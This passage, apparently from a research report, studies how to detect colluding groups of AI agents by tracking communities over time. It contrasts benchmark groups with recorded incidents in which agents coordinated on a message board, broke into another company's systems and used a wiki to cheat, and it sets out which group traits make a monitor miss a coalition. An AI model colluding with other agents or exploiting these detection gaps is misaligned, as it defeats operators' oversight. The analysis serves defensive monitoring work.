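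People who moved to a new group and stayed there had usually become more similar to it beforehand, in the hashtags they used and their position in the network. This could be a useful early sign of recruitment. But the overlapping seven-day windows may have exaggerated how gradual the moves were. If a user switches completely on one day, the first window to include the switch contains one day of new behaviour, the next contains two, and the change appears to take a week. In a follow-up paper, *Insights into using temporal coordinated behaviour*, Sartori, Tardelli and colleagues analyse the messages that users were exposed to, as a first step towards measuring influence.

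Tardelli and colleagues tested the method on a third dataset of 75,845 Twitter users, including known accounts from a campaign by the government of Honduras. The F1 score ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 depending on the time windows, compared with 0.82 for a single graph of the whole month. Three-day windows that started two days apart scored highest. Tracking over time therefore improved detection with some windows and worsened it with others.

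Even the best score is probably optimistic. Tardelli and colleagues chose the settings using the same labelled accounts they used to measure the score. They also left out every community with no campaign accounts, so the score doesn't count false alarms about communities of only ordinary users. A monitor of AI agents would have no labels for deciding which groups to leave out.

### How planted groups differ from recorded ones

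The table compares typical planted groups with these two records:

| Property | Planted groups | Hugging Face board | Election groups on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often 5 to 100 members | About 1,200 agents | Ten main groups among about 11,000 users per British snapshot |
| Density | Often 20% to 100% of possible ties | At most about 3.4% by addressed messages, or 100% if the board links everyone | About 0.3% of all pairs in a British snapshot |
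| Hubs | Usually none | One board and about a dozen main coordinators | Popular posts, which the method down-weights |
| Speed of growth | Full size at once, or a fixed percentage per step | 53 agents in three hours, about 1,200 in five days | One group nearly doubled in five days |
| Turnover | A fixed share per snapshot | New batches on two days, then many exits at one moment | Most groups kept between 18% and 79% of members throughout |
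| Overlap of membership | Usually one group per agent | Task teams and projects at the same time | One group per user per snapshot, because of the method |
| Background traffic | Random ties, sometimes with honest groups | No permitted contact between agents | Other very active users |

The density of the Hugging Face group is an estimate. Wijk and colleagues identified 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents, and 1,200 agents can form 719,400 pairs. Even if every message had gone to a different pair, only 3.4% of the pairs would have been in contact. Their rule for recognizing such messages probably missed many, but twice as many messages would still have connected less than 7% of the pairs.

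Benchmarks that plant much denser groups will therefore give scores that are too high. With the value of $\alpha$ used earlier, the formula of Cazabet and colleagues would give a group of 1,200 about 24% of its possible ties, seven times the estimate for the Hugging Face group.

Planted coalitions are also too easy to track if every agent belongs to only one group, because an algorithm that assigns each agent to one group can get a perfect score. On the Hugging Face board, that algorithm could have captured an agent's task team or its project, but not both. Steady turnover makes tracking too easy as well. A planted group that replaces 20% of its members per snapshot always has an overlap of 0.67 with its previous version, while a real group may lose most of its members in one minute.

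Size has the opposite effect. A benchmark of five-agent coalitions will underestimate how well a detector would find a group of 1,200. The formula from Taylor and colleagues shows how much size can make up for low density. The table assumes that 20,000 agents were running and that 0.1% of the pairs outside the group had a recorded tie. It gives the smallest group the method could detect, first if every addressed message went to a different pair and then if the messages reached only a quarter as many pairs.

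| Period | Agents in the group | Limit if every message reached a new pair | Limit with a quarter as many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three hours | 53 | 13 | 54 |
| Whole record | About 1,200 | 134 | About 590 |

The calculation for the first three hours assumes that 39% of the messages were addressed to particular agents, as in the full record. By the end, the group would have been easy to detect in either case. After three hours, when a warning would have been most valuable, detection could have depended on how often the same agents wrote to each other. An operator should therefore compare a benchmark with the first hours of a recorded case as well as its final size.

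Background traffic can also make a score too low. A benchmark with many honest teams produces false alarms that could not occur in a deployment where all contact is forbidden. If the deployment has honest teams but the benchmark has only random ties, the score will be too high.

A benchmark without hubs can give a detector a score that is too low or too high. If the monitor keeps the message board in its data, an object used by 1,200 supposedly isolated agents will stand out, so the score will be too low. If the monitor removes the board as ordinary infrastructure, most of the evidence disappears, so the score will be too high. Fast growth similarly helps a detector that looks for sudden changes but can make one that matches members between snapshots lose track of the group.

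Copying the recorded cases exactly would create another bias, because they are cases that somebody noticed. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company's systems and rarely tried to hide from people. A quieter coalition might never be recorded. Mannocci and colleagues describe campaigns of varying duration, from state campaigns that continued for years or even decades to brief, intense bursts by disposable accounts. A good benchmark should include small and quiet coalitions alongside some that grow quickly, depend on a hub and lose many members at once.

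### The wiki data as a possible test

Wijk and colleagues studied the Hugging Face records on OpenAI's premises, but anyone can download the data from the wiki incident. The investigators published about 18,000 posts on collusion.wiki, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, and invite others to analyse them. Willison has converted the data into a 68-megabyte database. The investigators believe these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face, so the data could provide a second case.

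A limited search in December 2026 found no published study that ran dynamic community detection on it. Murtuza's analysis is still the closest.

The agents edited the wikis on 26 of the 30 days up to June 22, which is long enough for tracking, but daily snapshots would probably be too coarse. In one task, the agents had about 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of about 43 minutes, so a single day could include several sets of agents with different questions. Shorter snapshots would separate these sets better, but most of the edits came in one week, so many of the earlier snapshots would be nearly empty.

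A tracker would probably group agents that had the same questions, because those agents used the same pages. The page names often describe the task, so a researcher could use them to check the groups. This would test whether the tracker can recover task teams, but not whether it can tell honest teams from colluding ones, because these agents were using the wiki to cheat.

Gaps in the data would affect the result. The main wiki reliably keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, so some short messages may be missing, and a few deleted pages are lost. The data also leaves out the agents' private reasoning, so it is hard to confirm who was working with whom. The investigators removed all ordinary human activity except the moderators' deletions. A researcher could use the data to measure how quickly a tracker finds the agents' groups, but would need other logs to measure how often it falsely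 flags honest groups.
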